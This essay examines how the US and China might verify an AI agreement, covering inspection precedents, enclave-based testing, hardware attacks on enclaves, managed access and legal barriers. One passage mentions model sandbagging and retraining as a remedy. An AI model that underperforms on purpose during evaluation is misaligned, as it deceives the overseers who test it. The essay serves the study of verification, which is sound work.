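Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, sends the inspectors. Its 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and with at least 31 votes.

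No state has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection. One reason is diplomatic risk, since the accuser must name a suspect publicly and could be wrong. Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, add that states have not invoked the right when a great power protects the suspected violator. Russia defended Syria, for instance, and no state demanded a challenge inspection there, even though OPCW inspectors found gaps in Syria's declared stocks for years after it joined the treaty in 2013. A US law also weakens the right by letting the president refuse inspections in the United States on national security grounds.

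Challenge inspections worked better when the stakes were lower. The Stockholm Document of 1986, an agreement among 35 countries in Europe and North America, let four-person teams inspect large military exercises at short notice, with no right of refusal. Harahan counts five such inspections in 1987. A country could ask to see an exercise without accusing its neighbour of wrongdoing, and the limit of one challenge a year from each country outside the host's alliance kept the visits from becoming harassment. For AI, a small annual allowance of short-notice visits that each side used routinely would probably be more useful than a right reserved for emergencies.

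Leklem and Maheshwari propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no one has to make an accusation. This would help with political reluctance, but someone would have to set the trigger, and a host could dispute the reading. Slow access is another problem. Under the chemical treaty, a host may take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the suspect site. Nerve agents can leave traces for much longer than that, but a lab could delete a model in minutes. A secret site with 10,000 advanced chips could also finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the meantime.

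The treaty's routine inspections offer a more encouraging precedent. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 a year at industrial sites, many of them owned by private chemical companies. The industry had helped design the rules. Companies also had commercial reasons to want their governments to join, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. Members also receive help with peaceful uses of chemistry, which Wasil and colleagues see as a possible model for sharing the benefits of AI.

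Chemical weapons inspectors can look for chemicals on an agreed list, and Leklem and Maheshwari observe that the procedures from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have barely changed. An AI inspector would instead have to judge whether a general-purpose system was dangerous, using methods that might need revision every 6 to 24 months.

### What do 99 inspection mechanisms show?

Researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre have built a database of 128 arms control agreements made since 1817. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used it in *Who Watches?* to compare 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. The table gives their results as counts, some calculated from the percentages.

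| Type of agreement | Inspected by another party | Inspected by a treaty or outside body | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Multilateral | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| **All** | **78** | **21** | **99** |

In agreements between two states, the parties nearly always inspect each other. International or treaty bodies run only about a fifth of all inspection mechanisms, but they run 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections. These make up about 43 per cent of the bodies' mechanisms (9 of 21), compared with 5 per cent (4 of 78) of those in which one party inspects another. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral arrangements for AI and preparing an international inspectorate for later.

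Each entry in these data is an inspection mechanism in an agreement, so one treaty can have several entries. Coders recorded the kind of inspector, how much access the inspector would have, and whether the purpose was to check an initial declaration, an update, a challenged activity or a completed obligation. Each mechanism counts once however often states use it, so the unused challenge inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention count as much as a mechanism that sent hundreds of teams abroad. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors alone carried out 452 inspections, not counting the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

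The 58 out of 61 figure is also weaker evidence than it appears. Two states that sign a treaty have little reason to create an international organisation to enforce it, so the result follows partly from the number of signatories. Negotiators often copied provisions from one US–Soviet treaty into the next, so the mechanisms are not independent. The data cannot show how many violations the inspectors missed, or why other states failed to reach any agreement. The number of agreements is also uncertain, since Leklem and Maheshwari used the same 99 mechanisms but counted 33 treaties. Both analyses came out of a two-day research event in April 2026.

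Another team at the event, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how demanding they were in *Trust but Quantify*, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. START scored 58.69, New START 56.84 and the INF Treaty 53.74, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, scored 18.82. They attribute the high scores to the two superpowers being equally able and motivated to demand strict checks of each other. The United States and China may be in a similar position on AI. But a treaty's score is a poor guide to how long the access it permits will last, since inspections under New START stopped even though it had the second-highest score.

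States also accepted such checks for only a short period. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) counts 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Nearly 40 per cent of the 128 agreements it covers had no oversight.

Strict inspection does not seem to have deterred states from joining treaties. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026) found no significant link between the number of verification mechanisms in a treaty and the share of signatories that failed to ratify it. They are cautious about applying this finding to AI because companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with looser rules. Two governments that together host most frontier labs could reduce that risk by inspecting any large data centre their companies use abroad, but they would need consent from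 the countries where the data centres are located. The United States needed similar consent for the INF inspections because many of its missiles were in Western Europe.

### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

More recently, the United States gained access to private records that China had refused to open. A 2002 US law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect every firm that audits companies listed on US stock exchanges, including foreign firms. China blocked full inspections for more than a decade, citing sovereignty and state secrecy. Then in 2020 the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, whose shares traded in New York, admitted that staff had invented about $300 million of sales.

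Congress responded that December with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required US exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk. In August 2022 the PCAOB and two Chinese authorities signed a protocol that let the American inspectors choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview the staff. Inspectors could view certain sensitive information but not take it away.

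More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. They examined eight audits, four by KPMG's firm in mainland China and four by PwC's in Hong Kong. In seven of them, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. The PCAOB announced in December that it had obtained complete access for the first time, and a year later it fined three Chinese firms a total of $7.9 million for misconduct that included cheating on training exams.

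The threat worked because Washington controlled something Chinese companies wanted and set a deadline. The pressure would be weaker against an AI lab that earns little in the United States, and much weaker against one that releases its models as free downloads. The arrangement also gave China no matching right to inspect American auditors, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept such one-sided terms for its most strategically important technology.

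The most sensitive companies avoided the inspections. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including the oil producers PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A voluntary AI scheme could similarly lose military and state laboratories, while the commercial labs that stayed passed every test. The PCAOB's method of inspecting auditors instead of the companies they audit would still be useful, because a foreign government could check the work of a lab's domestic auditors without placing its own people permanently in the lab. Its inspectors would still have to see some of the lab's secrets to judge the auditors' work.

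### Huawei's code in Banbury

The Chinese company Huawei had supplied equipment to Britain's telephone networks since the mid-2000s, and British officials worried that the Chinese government could use it to spy or cut off communications. In 2010, under an agreement with the British government, Huawei opened its software to inspection by setting up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury. Huawei owned the centre and paid its staff, who had high-level British security clearance and could read the source code.

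Huawei agreed to this because it wanted to keep selling to British operators. After a parliamentary committee complained in 2013 that the company was in effect policing itself, the government created an oversight board under a senior official from GCHQ, its electronic intelligence agency.

In 2019 the oversight board reported that the centre had found serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering. One product contained 70 full copies of a common encryption library, in four versions, some of them old and vulnerable. British officials blamed the defects on poor work and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion on improving its engineering, but the board said it could give only limited assurance about the long-term risks.

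The staff also struggled to confirm that they were examining the right software. Computers run a translated version of the source code, and when the centre translated Huawei's code itself, it often could not reproduce the version in use on British networks. Inspectors at a frontier lab would have the same difficulty unless they could see the model file on the company's servers and compare its hash with that of the model they tested.

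Britain banned Huawei's 5G equipment for political reasons, and nothing the centre had found in ten years of reading code led directly to the decision. In January 2020 the government decided to allow the company a limited role in the new 5G networks. In May the United States restricted Huawei's supply of chips, and British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for products built with unfamiliar replacements. In July the government banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove what they already had by the end of 2027.

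Source code was also easier to inspect than a frontier model. An expert can read a line of code and explain what it does, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a model's billions of weights. Even with cleared staff and the company's cooperation, Britain could show that Huawei was careless but could not rule out that it was hostile. American inspectors in a Chinese lab, or Chinese inspectors in an American one, should expect to find poor engineering long before they can be certain whether the lab intends harm.

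## Can outsiders be let in without giving away secrets?

British inspectors could read Huawei's code without anyone in Britain wanting to copy it, but American and Chinese inspectors would enter labs whose methods companies back home would want. This creates a transparency–security trade-off, because access good enough to reveal cheating may also reveal things a rival can exploit.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a deal between a state that might secretly arm and a state that monitors it. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to make it not worthwhile, which sets a minimum level of access. It also must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and attack or rearm, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible, even one that would leave both states better off. If monitoring revealed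 nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible in the model, because the monitored state could safely give as much access as the deal required.

An invented example shows how inspectors can need more access than is safe to give them. Let *s* be the share of a lab's records that they may read. Suppose they detect cheating with probability 0.2 + 0.7*s*, and that deterring it takes a probability of at least 60 per cent. They then need at least 57 per cent of the records. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 10 to the inspecting state, while breaking it and using what the inspectors learned is worth 4 + 15*s*. The state gains by breaking it once they have read more than 40 per cent, so no level of access both deters cheating and keeps the state in the agreement. If the lab could hide enough technical detail to cut the 15 to 5, breaking the agreement would be worth at most 9, and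 the inspectors could safely read everything else.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow it. Because of the obstruction, the world never became convinced that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the war in 2003. A lab that refuses inspectors may likewise be protecting other secrets rather than hiding a violation.

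The trade-off is worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and when the evidence sits beside other secrets. AI research often has all of these features. The log that shows how many chips a training run used may also contain the recipe for the model. Counting the chips themselves is much less sensitive. Harack and colleagues think that someone walking through a data centre would see little beyond the layout, equipment and cables they came to check. They advise states to keep AI hardware away from military sites so that this stays true.

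### Whose secrets are at risk?

| Secret | Why the other side might need it | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | To test the model fully | Run, alter or copy the model |
| Training methods | To check what kind of training took place | Build a similar model with less trial and error |
| Security weaknesses | To judge whether a thief could take the model | Break in later |
| Customer data | To see how people really use the model | Spy on companies, officials and private citizens |
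| Test questions | To check that the test is fair | Train a model to pass, or learn about weapons |

Identical inspection rights would shrink the leader's advantage, because the leader has more methods to lose. Suppose one lab knows ten useful techniques and its rival knows six, five of which they share. If each could see everything, the follower would gain five techniques and the leader one. American companies currently have the strongest models and keep the weights private, while any Chinese lab that publishes its weights has already given up that secret. The United States would therefore probably lose more technology than China.

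China would have more to lose in other ways. Coe and Vaynman argue that the same inspection is riskier for a closed state than an open one, because outsiders already know less about the closed state. American inspectors reading a Chinese lab's messages might learn about its military customers, its dealings with censors or how it obtains chips.

Testers have secrets to protect too, since good biology and cyber tests draw on weapons knowledge and working attacks. If American testers ran these tests on a Chinese company's servers, the company could record the questions, and its government could read them. Chinese testers would face the same risk on American servers. Using only public questions would avoid this risk but would let developers train their models on the test.

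### A test that neither side can watch

A secure enclave is hardware that shields a computation from the machine's owner. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working prototype of a test in which the developer does not see the questions and the tester does not see the weights. Adapted to two governments, it would work as follows:

1. Both sides inspect the machines and agree on the software that will manage the test.
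2. The enclave starts that software and creates two digital keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock data, but only the private key, which stays inside the enclave, can unlock it.
3. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement that identifies the software and the public key. Both sides check it before they send anything.
4. The developer locks its weights, and the tester locks its questions and marking program. Each sends them to the enclave.
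5. The enclave unlocks both, calculates their hashes and runs the test in a sealed-off area, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the system.
6. Only the agreed result leaves, such as a total score. A second attestation ties that score to the hashes of the model and the test, and both sides keep a copy.

A dishonest tester could write a scoring program that hides part of the model's weights in the scores it reports. The leak would be tiny, because a whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries less than 7 bits. A thousand scores would carry less than a kilobyte, while a large model's weights can fill a terabyte. But a valuable detail of the model's design might fit into a few scores. Harack and colleagues would therefore let each side read the other's code before it runs and keep only the sensitive data hidden.

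This secrecy weakens the test because specialists who can't read the answers can't follow up on a strange one. If the two sides disagreed about badly written questions, as in the 30-day example, their only evidence would be a score. Harack and colleagues add that the method cannot by itself verify a computation that uses outside tools such as the internet, which excludes many realistic tests of AI agents. The method works best with fixed questions that a program can mark.

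An enclave could also let testers retrain a model without letting them take a copy of its weights. This would be valuable because retraining was the most effective remedy for sandbagging in the game run by Taylor and colleagues, and few developers would let a rival retrain their model any other way.

### What does the protection cost?

Schnabl and colleagues put 500 questions from each of three standard tests to a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) cost $5.80 in an enclave on Amazon's cloud and $2.61 on similar processors without the enclave, so the protection slightly more than doubled the cost. An unprotected graphics chip cost only $0.12 for the same work and ran about 100 times as fast, but the prototype's enclaves could not use such chips.

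Limited memory also forced the researchers to compress the model. It answered 51 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly in the enclave, compared with 59 per cent for the uncompressed version on the graphics chip. Compression would hardly be acceptable in a treaty test, because the tested model would not be the one the developer released.

Newer chips remove most of this slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips, with the protection on and then off. With well-configured software, protection slowed question answering by about 1 to 3 per cent and training by 10 to 13 per cent. Unsuitable settings raised the slowdown to 30 to 40 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology, but their method is fair.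 At these rates, retraining that normally takes 20 hours would take about 23, which would fit easily within a 30-day test.

They measured only speed and took it for granted that the protection works. Between rival governments, that is the harder question.

### What if the host owns the building?

In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks on enclaves, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both use a small device that an attacker inserts between a computer's memory module and its slot. As long as the encryption key stays the same, the processor encrypts identical data at the same memory address identically each time. TEE.fail looks for these repetitions in the encrypted traffic, while Battering RAM makes several addresses point to the same location in memory. Both attacks can extract secrets, and only a change to the processor's hardware would fix the flaw.

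Enclaves are not designed to withstand a physical attacker, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), so their users have to trust whoever runs the site as well as the hardware's maker. Machines in a well-guarded data centre are safer because outsiders can't reach the memory slots. But if one government hosts the test, the guards work for a government that may itself want to break into the enclave.

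AI chips also have weaknesses. Nvidia's H100 leaves its own memory and the links between chips unprotected, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), although the later B100 encrypts both. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that Nvidia's security design isn't meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. A host might not even need to open the chip, because Harack and colleagues report that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a protected chip.

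The party that doesn't own the test site carries most of the risk. If the test runs at the developer's site, the developer's government could read the tester's secret questions. If it also extracted the hardware's signing key, it could forge an attestation for a test that never took place. If the test runs at the tester's site, the tester's government could copy the model's weights.

Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Nvidia and Intel are American companies, so Beijing would have to believe that Washington had not arranged a backdoor. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several kinds of hardware, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. Suppose an American chip and a Chinese chip each independently have a 10 per cent chance of a hidden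 flaw. Both results would be unreliable only if both chips were flawed, a 1 per cent chance. But a flaw in either chip could leak the secrets, and the chance that at least one is flawed is 19 per cent.

Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of protected testing to be available soon, though they doubted whether existing chips could withstand an attack by a state. MIRI repeated those doubts in 2026 and urged researchers to start work on secure tests well before governments need them. Even Harack and colleagues, who are more optimistic, know of no civilian AI data centre that experts believe could resist a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities.

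*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two pilot projects that have begun some of this work. Amodo is building a system that reruns samples of a data centre's work to check the owner's account of it. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded red team attacks verification tools and publishes the results, including the failures. Withstanding such a team would be far better evidence for a tool than passing a speed test, though a team with a government's full resources might still defeat tools that this one could not.

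### Mathematical proofs and shared sites

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer would publish a hash of its weights, run the model on the tester's question and prove that those weights produced the answer. The tester could check the proof without seeing the weights or relying on the security of any chip or building. In the simplest version, however, the developer sees the question because it runs the model, so the method protects the developer's secrets but not the tester's.

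It is also extremely slow. Schnabl and colleagues say existing methods are orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. If that means a factor of a thousand, a one-hour test would take six weeks, longer than the 30-day review. Harack and colleagues consider these proofs impractical at scale and are unsure whether the proofs could be used to answer most of the questions an AI agreement would raise. A proof can show that a model gave a particular answer, but a person or another program still has to judge whether the answer would help someone make a weapon.

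A jointly controlled site would address the risk of physical tampering. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a neutral country that both sides would inspect, guard and monitor. Nothing could enter or leave without the consent of both, and either could reserve the right to wipe the machines in an emergency. Baker and colleagues suggest a smaller "trusted cluster" of chips that both sides would physically secure. Enclaves would be much safer at such a site, because an attacker would have to tamper with the memory in front of the other side's guards.

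Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but the site would face security problems that have no publicly known solution. Disconnecting it from outside networks would keep the data in, but would also make it harder for the two governments to monitor the site remotely and notice tampering. The host country could still seize the building, so each government would want to be able to destroy its data before anyone reached the machines.

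| Method | Whom both sides must trust | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave in one side's building | The chip maker and the host | About 1–3% for tests and 10–13% for training, on recent chips | The host can tamper with the machines |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody, if the mathematics is sound | Orders of magnitude slower than an enclave | Simple versions expose the questions |
| Enclave at a joint site | The chip maker | Unknown, since nobody has built one for this purpose | Two capable states could both attack it |

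### Rules for human visitors

Secrets need a different kind of protection when auditors read logs or question staff. Managed access is a set of rules that lets inspectors answer an agreed question without seeing unrelated secrets. Chemical weapons inspectors already follow such rules, as did the inspectors who counted covered warheads under New START.

Suppose inspectors at a lab want to know whether a job exceeded a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. They leave their phones, watches and cameras outside, and an escort takes them to a computer. The lab covers the parts of the screen that show the code and the data, but leaves the number of chips and the running time visible. The job used 5,000 chips for seven days. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, that comes to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the inspectors can tell that the job exceeded the limit without learning how the model works.

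The same approach could apply to interviews. Inspectors might submit their questions in advance, and the two governments would agree on which kinds to allow. "Who approved this run?" would be acceptable, but "Why did you change the training data?" might not be.

The main weakness is that the lab chooses what to cover. The lab could label a forbidden experiment a trade secret, or show a false number of chips on the visible part of the screen. An inspector from a neutral country could read the full record, compare it with the data centre's own measurements, and tell both governments only whether the job broke the rule.

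Harack and colleagues describe a strict version of this for disputes that automatic checks can't settle. A human assessor would examine the material at a closed site and send out only one bit of information per judgement, indicating whether the material is compliant. Because the assessor's memory can't be wiped afterwards like a computer's, the assessor might have to accept a ban of several years on working for any government or major AI company. The most extreme version would require the assessor to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases. Both governments' intelligence services would also have an obvious reason to recruit the assessor.

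Managed access works well when inspectors already suspect a particular job. It is much less useful for finding violations nobody suspected, because inspectors see only what they need to answer a specific question. Whole-lab inspection would let them browse messages, code and logs until something looked wrong, but its supporters have to explain how a lab could allow that without giving away its secrets.

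### Are the secrets already lost?

AI Frontiers argues that states can steal most of these secrets anyway because labs are so open. Employees move between labs, publish research and post breakthroughs on company-wide message channels. A foreign government can also bribe or coerce insiders, exploit flaws in networking software or hide spyware in hardware before it reaches the lab. Even if labs closed the obvious gaps, according to the essay, a country that raced ahead would soon see its secrets leak and its rival catch up.

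If that is true, it weakens the trade-off considerably. Harack and colleagues make the same point more generally, arguing that an inspection does no harm to security where spies have already learned everything it might accidentally reveal. Coe and Vaynman's history offers some support. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships without admitting inspectors because espionage was enough to verify the limits.

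The conclusion depends on how much has leaked, and the essay gives no estimate. Full access would give a rival the last 10 per cent of a lab's useful secrets if it already had 90 per cent, but would more than triple what it knew if it had only 30 per cent. If the accusation that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model is true, it is weak evidence for the lower figure, because a company that could easily obtain the weights or the training recipe would have less reason to imitate the model from its answers.

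Stolen fragments are also less useful than lasting, lawful access. A thief may not know whether a stolen file is complete, out of date or planted as a trap. An inspector who stays for two years can follow a project from the first idea to the finished model and ask the engineers to explain it. The inspector also learns which ideas failed, which could save a competitor months of expensive experiments. A lab that discovers a thief can cut off access and call the police, but it would have to keep admitting an inspector even if the inspector's notes were just as useful to a competitor. Those notes might also show where the lab's defences are weak, which would make later theft easier.

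The argument also depends on labs remaining easy to steal from. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. This works because weights are so large. If a model fills 2 terabytes and only 10 gigabytes a day can leave unnoticed, a thief needs 200 days to copy it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that confining weights to one or a few data centres would take one to five years of work. Training methods are harder to protect, since an employee can leave with a good idea in their head. Still, each improvement in security leaves rivals with fewer of a lab's secrets, so the lab gives up more by granting full access.

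While an agreement limits what both sides may build, a follower can't do much with the leader's methods. But when the agreement ends, the follower keeps everything it has learned and can start racing from nearly the same point as the leader. A leader that expects this might refuse to sign, even if it trusts its rival to obey the rules while the agreement lasts.

Delaying inspections could reduce that risk. Harack and colleagues list the time between an activity and its inspection among the terms states would have to negotiate. If a training method loses half its commercial value every six months, a rival that sees it after a year gets a quarter of the original value. But inspectors who waited a year for every record would discover a forbidden training run long after it had finished. A lab could instead release each job's chip count and running time immediately and hold back the code for a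 year, unless those figures gave inspectors a reason to ask for it sooner.

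## Do sovereignty and distrust rule such a regime out?

Sovereignty, a state's right to govern its own territory, lets a state refuse or accept foreign inspections of its frontier AI labs. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, ruling on a dispute over Germany's Kiel Canal, held that making binding promises to other states is an exercise of sovereignty. Under such promises, the United States and China have both admitted chemical weapons inspectors since the late 1990s and opened some civilian nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A government that agrees to inspections must also change any domestic law that would prevent them. Today, a frontier lab that admitted a rival state's inspectors would risk breaking its own country's laws, even if engineers could protect every secret.

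### Which American laws stand in the way?

Under US export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Letting the person look at a screen can be enough. A lab would therefore need a Commerce Department licence to show a Chinese inspector any code that it would need a licence to send to China. Published information is exempt, so the inspector could study an open-weight model without a licence.

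A willing president could remove this obstacle fairly easily, because the Commerce Department can grant licences and write exceptions. Its regulations already contain an exception for international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Classified work is harder, because a lab that runs models for the American military would have to separate that work from everything else before an inspector arrived.

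The US Constitution is a more serious constraint because no treaty can override it. The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The government can inspect a lab without a warrant if the lab consents, but otherwise it normally needs one, as the Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety inspections. A judge can issue an administrative warrant without evidence of wrongdoing if the inspection follows a neutral plan, such as visiting every lab above a certain size four times a year.

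Chemical weapons inspections work within these limits. When the Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required a warrant if a site's owner refuses entry. A routine inspection needs an administrative warrant, and a challenge inspection needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. A 1998 law made it illegal to obstruct an authorised inspection and let companies seek compensation from the US government if inspectors took their property. The same rules could cover a visit to a lab or data centre. But if the suspicion behind a challenge inspection came from a Chinese spy, Beijing would probably not want to show the evidence to an American judge.

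Whole-lab inspection would go well beyond what chemical weapons inspectors do, because it would let foreigners continuously read a lab's messages, code and logs. Congress could make accepting such inspection a condition of a licence to train frontier models, as it does for nuclear power plants. The Supreme Court relaxes the warrant rule for closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. Other businesses must normally have a chance to object to a search before a neutral decision-maker. An inspection law would probably survive a court challenge if it gave labs a fast way to object, but one that gave inspectors an unlimited right to browse might not.

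If inspections passed a lab's trade secrets to its competitors, the US government might owe the lab their value, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. American law protects whistleblowers who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime, but not those who tell a foreign inspector. Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can bring 15 years in prison. An agreement that relied on staff to expose violations would have to extend the protection to those who report to foreign inspectors.

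### What would China have to change?

Chinese law leaves more to officials' discretion. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers science, technology and the economy as well as military matters. A 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law widened the definition of spying to include obtaining any documents or data related to national security and interests. An auditor can't know in advance where the legal limits are, and a routine question about how a lab got its chips might be illegal. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and detained five Chinese employees.

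A treaty could give foreign inspectors immunity, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. China could then expel an inspector it suspected of spying, but could not prosecute them. The Chinese engineers who answered the inspectors' questions would not have immunity, so the government would also have to specify what the engineers may reveal.

Other Chinese rules already allow for agreements with foreign governments. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, but requires the authorities to handle foreign requests in line with treaties. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access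 through websites or APIs, and it exempts technology that is already public. American testers could therefore send questions to an unreleased Chinese model on its developer's servers, but moving a restricted model's weights to a joint test site in a third country would probably require a licence.

China's dispute with American audit inspectors suggests that Beijing can quickly change rules that restrict foreign inspectors. Its confidentiality rules for companies listed abroad had required Chinese regulators to lead any on-site inspection. In 2022 China signed a protocol that let the Americans in, and six months later it issued new rules without that requirement.

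| Obstacle | What could remove it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | A licence or a new exception | Classified work |
| US limits on searches | The lab's consent, or a statute that provides for warrants | Limits on open-ended browsing |
| US trade secret law | Legal cover for staff who talk to inspectors | Possibly very large claims for compensation |
| Chinese secrecy and espionage laws | Immunity for inspectors and a list of what staff may reveal | Officials' power to declare something secret later |
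| Chinese data and export rules | Official approval under an agreement | The government's power to withdraw that approval |

The legal obstacles are therefore mostly the time and votes needed for approval. A US treaty needs two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote, though Congress could instead approve an agreement as an ordinary law with a majority in each house. Either way, a later president could withdraw, as Trump did from the INF Treaty. A Chinese ministry could also classify the records that inspectors most wanted to see.

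### Who should the inspectors be?

| Inspector | Competence | Impartiality | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival state | High | Low | Good for the government that sends them, poor for the host |
| Rival companies | Highest | Low, since they profit from a competitor's delay | Poor |
| An international body | Low at first, since it would have to recruit from nothing | Potentially high | Better in Beijing than in Washington |
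| A network of national institutes | High in a few members | Doubtful to Beijing while most members are American partners | Poor unless China joins |
| Neutral countries | Limited | Highest | Good for a small role |

The great advantage of using a rival state's own inspectors is that their government will believe them. In past bilateral arms control agreements, the parties nearly always inspected each other. The inspectors will be biased, but both sides know this in advance and can have their own specialists check the same evidence.

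Rival companies would understand the models best, but three US agencies, including the NSA, have accused six Chinese firms of theft. On September 8, 2026, the agencies said that the firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had run "malicious campaigns" to distil American models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China called the charge groundless. Even if it is, Washington is unlikely to give these firms early access to the best American models, as Musk's plan would require. American competition law is another difficulty, because an agreement among competitors to delay a product can look like a cartel, though Congress could grant an exemption for safety testing.

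The IAEA shows how an international body can make its inspectors acceptable. It proposes them by name, and a state can reject individuals without refusing inspection altogether. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supported discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations. But in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. Trump also said in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

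Using a network of existing institutes would avoid building an inspectorate from scratch. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The institutes would already have trained staff, and no single government would make the decision to pause.

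That power to pause also makes the proposal hard for either side to accept. The US government cut off even UK AISI's access for 17 days, so it would be very unlikely to let a group of foreign institutes halt an American training run. China has not joined the present network and would see the network's decisions as made by America's friends. China's own counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a coalition of research organisations without a regulator's powers.

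Auditors from neutral countries would arouse the least suspicion, but the United States and China have a poor record of using neutral inspectors. The 1953 armistice in Korea, where their armies had fought each other, created a commission of Swedes, Swiss, Poles and Czechoslovaks to check that neither side brought in reinforcements. Each side had nominated two of the countries. The American-led command accused the communist members of obstructing inspections in the North, and in 1956 the inspection teams left the ports they were monitoring.

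American and Chinese specialists should probably do the testing and auditing themselves, while a neutral country such as Switzerland or Singapore stores copies of the records and settles disputes about procedure. Each government would get its evidence from its own specialists, and the neutral country would need only a small expert staff. It could decide whether a disputed test should be repeated, but it would have much less chance of making a superpower accept the result.

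### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The present talks come from trade diplomacy. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", Sedensky reported. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls, a major Chinese grievance, out of the discussion.

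This arrangement gives the AI talks senior sponsors who meet often. It also puts economic officials, who don't test models, in charge of the talks and exposes the talks to the next tariff dispute. The current trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

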